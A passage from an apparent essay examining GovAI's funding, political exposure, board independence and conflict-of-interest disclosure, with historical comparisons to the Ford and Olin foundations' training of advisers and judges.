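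Some of the attacks are misleading. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* discusses a New York Post story about a report from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative campaign group. According to the story, a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving had given more than $611 million to "candidates (99.8% of whom are Democrats)", political groups and AI safety organisations. The 99.8% applies only to the candidates, and the passage doesn't give their share of the total, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that Democrats had received nearly all the money. Pixel Envy called the coverage deceptive.

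The same story quotes Nathan Leamer, who runs the industry-backed group Build American AI, warning that "AI doomerism" would make America fall behind. His side has money too. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, reports that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by executives at OpenAI, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised $140 million to influence the 2026 midterm elections.

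The left has often accused the network of serving Silicon Valley, while the right accuses it of crippling the industry. The accusations can't both be correct, but an adviser can lose access because of either one, since an official who doesn't believe an accusation may still decide that hiring the person isn't worth the trouble.

No GovAI alumnus is known to have lost or been refused a government job because of the association. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because employers seldom explain such decisions and rejected candidates seldom publicise them. GovAI's departure from Effective Ventures in 2024 isn't good evidence that the association did harm, because Effective Ventures had decided to let go of all the projects it sponsored, and GovAI would have had to leave even if it had wanted to stay.

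GovAI's more recent choices are consistent with trying to be useful to a Republican administration. In 2025 it studied export promotion and how the Department of Labor could carry out its duties under Trump's AI Action Plan. For 2026 it planned new branding and work on American competitiveness and how AI could increase economic growth. GovAI presents these choices as a response to what decision-makers need, which may be the whole explanation. Advisers who want to keep a new government's attention have to work on some of its priorities, and many think tanks did so after the 2024 election.

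The backlash also gives people a reason to hide their connections. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users suggest leaving out or playing down links to effective altruism. This is understandable if the label might end a conversation, but it is bad strategy, because a connection looks much worse when a journalist uncovers it than when it is listed on a biography page. Open Philanthropy disclosed the shared house when it announced the OpenAI grant, so critics could accuse it of a conflict of interest but not of a cover-up.

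### What Ford and Olin's money did

Philanthropists have paid to train future advisers before, with mixed results. In the 1950s the Ford Foundation began sending economists from the University of Indonesia to study in the United States, many of them at Berkeley. Some later taught at the Indonesian army's staff college. When General Suharto took power in the mid-1960s, he made several of the economists his advisers and then ministers. They helped control inflation, which had passed 600% in 1966.

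Ford's bet succeeded in that the economists it trained were ready when a government wanted them, but that government was a military regime that had come to power amid the killing of hundreds of thousands of people. Ford had chosen whom to train but had no control over who would use their skills or for what. Critics called the economists the Berkeley Mafia, and the name stuck.

The Olin Foundation is a closer parallel to GovAI's work with officials. Before it closed in 2005, it gave tens of millions of dollars to university programmes in law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to judge legal rules. Its director, James Piereson, later said that a dean who would refuse money for conservative legal studies might well accept it for law and economics. The subject looked neutral but tended to favour free markets.

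Olin also helped pay for short economics courses that the legal scholar Henry Manne organised for federal judges. About 40% of federal judges had attended one by 1990. The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu found that judges used more economic language, ruled against regulators more often and imposed longer prison sentences after attending. The courses didn't have to tell judges how to decide cases to influence their rulings.

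GovAI's twelve-week course for congressional staff could have a similar effect, whatever its teachers intend. If the syllabus spent three weeks on dangerous capabilities and none on labour law, a busy aide would get the impression that dangerous capabilities were the more serious problem. The comparison isn't exact, because Olin had a clear political purpose, whereas Open Philanthropy said it often didn't know which policies would do good. It is also somewhat encouraging that law and economics later became a standard subject, which liberal scholars teach and use too, and is now much less tied to its original funders.

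### Disclosure, boards and wider funding

GovAI doesn't say how much each funder gives, and some of its 2024 donors were anonymous. Outsiders can reconstruct part of its income only because Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish their own grants. GovAI's first audit, which covered its 2024 accounts, can show whether it recorded its money correctly but not whether it was independent of its donors.

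Its board has become more independent in one respect, because Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, left along with Dafoe when the board took its present form in 2024. GovAI says it vetted dozens of candidates before adding Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, but both came from fairly close to its existing network. Ding had worked with Dafoe at Oxford, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had been at FHI.

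Both are well qualified, and Ó hÉigeartaigh has shown that he will criticise an institution he once belonged to. But no one on the board obviously represents people who think GovAI's priorities are wrong. The British subsidiary had even less outside oversight when GovAI published its 2025 report. Two of its three directors were GovAI employees, although the American charity controls it.

In its report for 2024, GovAI promised to reduce its reliance on a "relatively small number of donors" and said it expected to hire a professional fundraiser. The 2025 report lists eleven new operations staff, none with the title of fundraiser. It also says that many people had given through two online donation platforms, but does not state how much.

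GovAI's reliance on Open Philanthropy seems to have changed little, judging by the published grants. Open Philanthropy's awards dated 2024 equaled about 58% of GovAI's spending that year. Those dated 2025 equaled at least 52%, not counting a May 2025 grant of undisclosed size. If that grant was more than about $600,000, the share didn't fall. Neither percentage is exact, because some awards cover more than one year. GovAI's spending nearly doubled over the same period, so other donors must have given much more just to keep the share steady. There is no sign yet that GovAI could lose its largest funder without severe cuts.

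The institutions that take advice are mostly responsible for rules on conflicts of interest. A ministry that accepts a secondee could publish who pays the person's salary, what they work on, and which decisions they must stay out of. GovAI could publish the same details without waiting for the ministry, unless the work was secret.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials publicly and let outsiders verify their claims, so that nobody has to rely on the reputation of a small circle. The code would work reasonably well for GovAI's papers, most of which anyone can already read and criticise. It would do much less for GovAI's memos to officials and its comments to AI companies on their safety frameworks, because most of those memos and comments are private.
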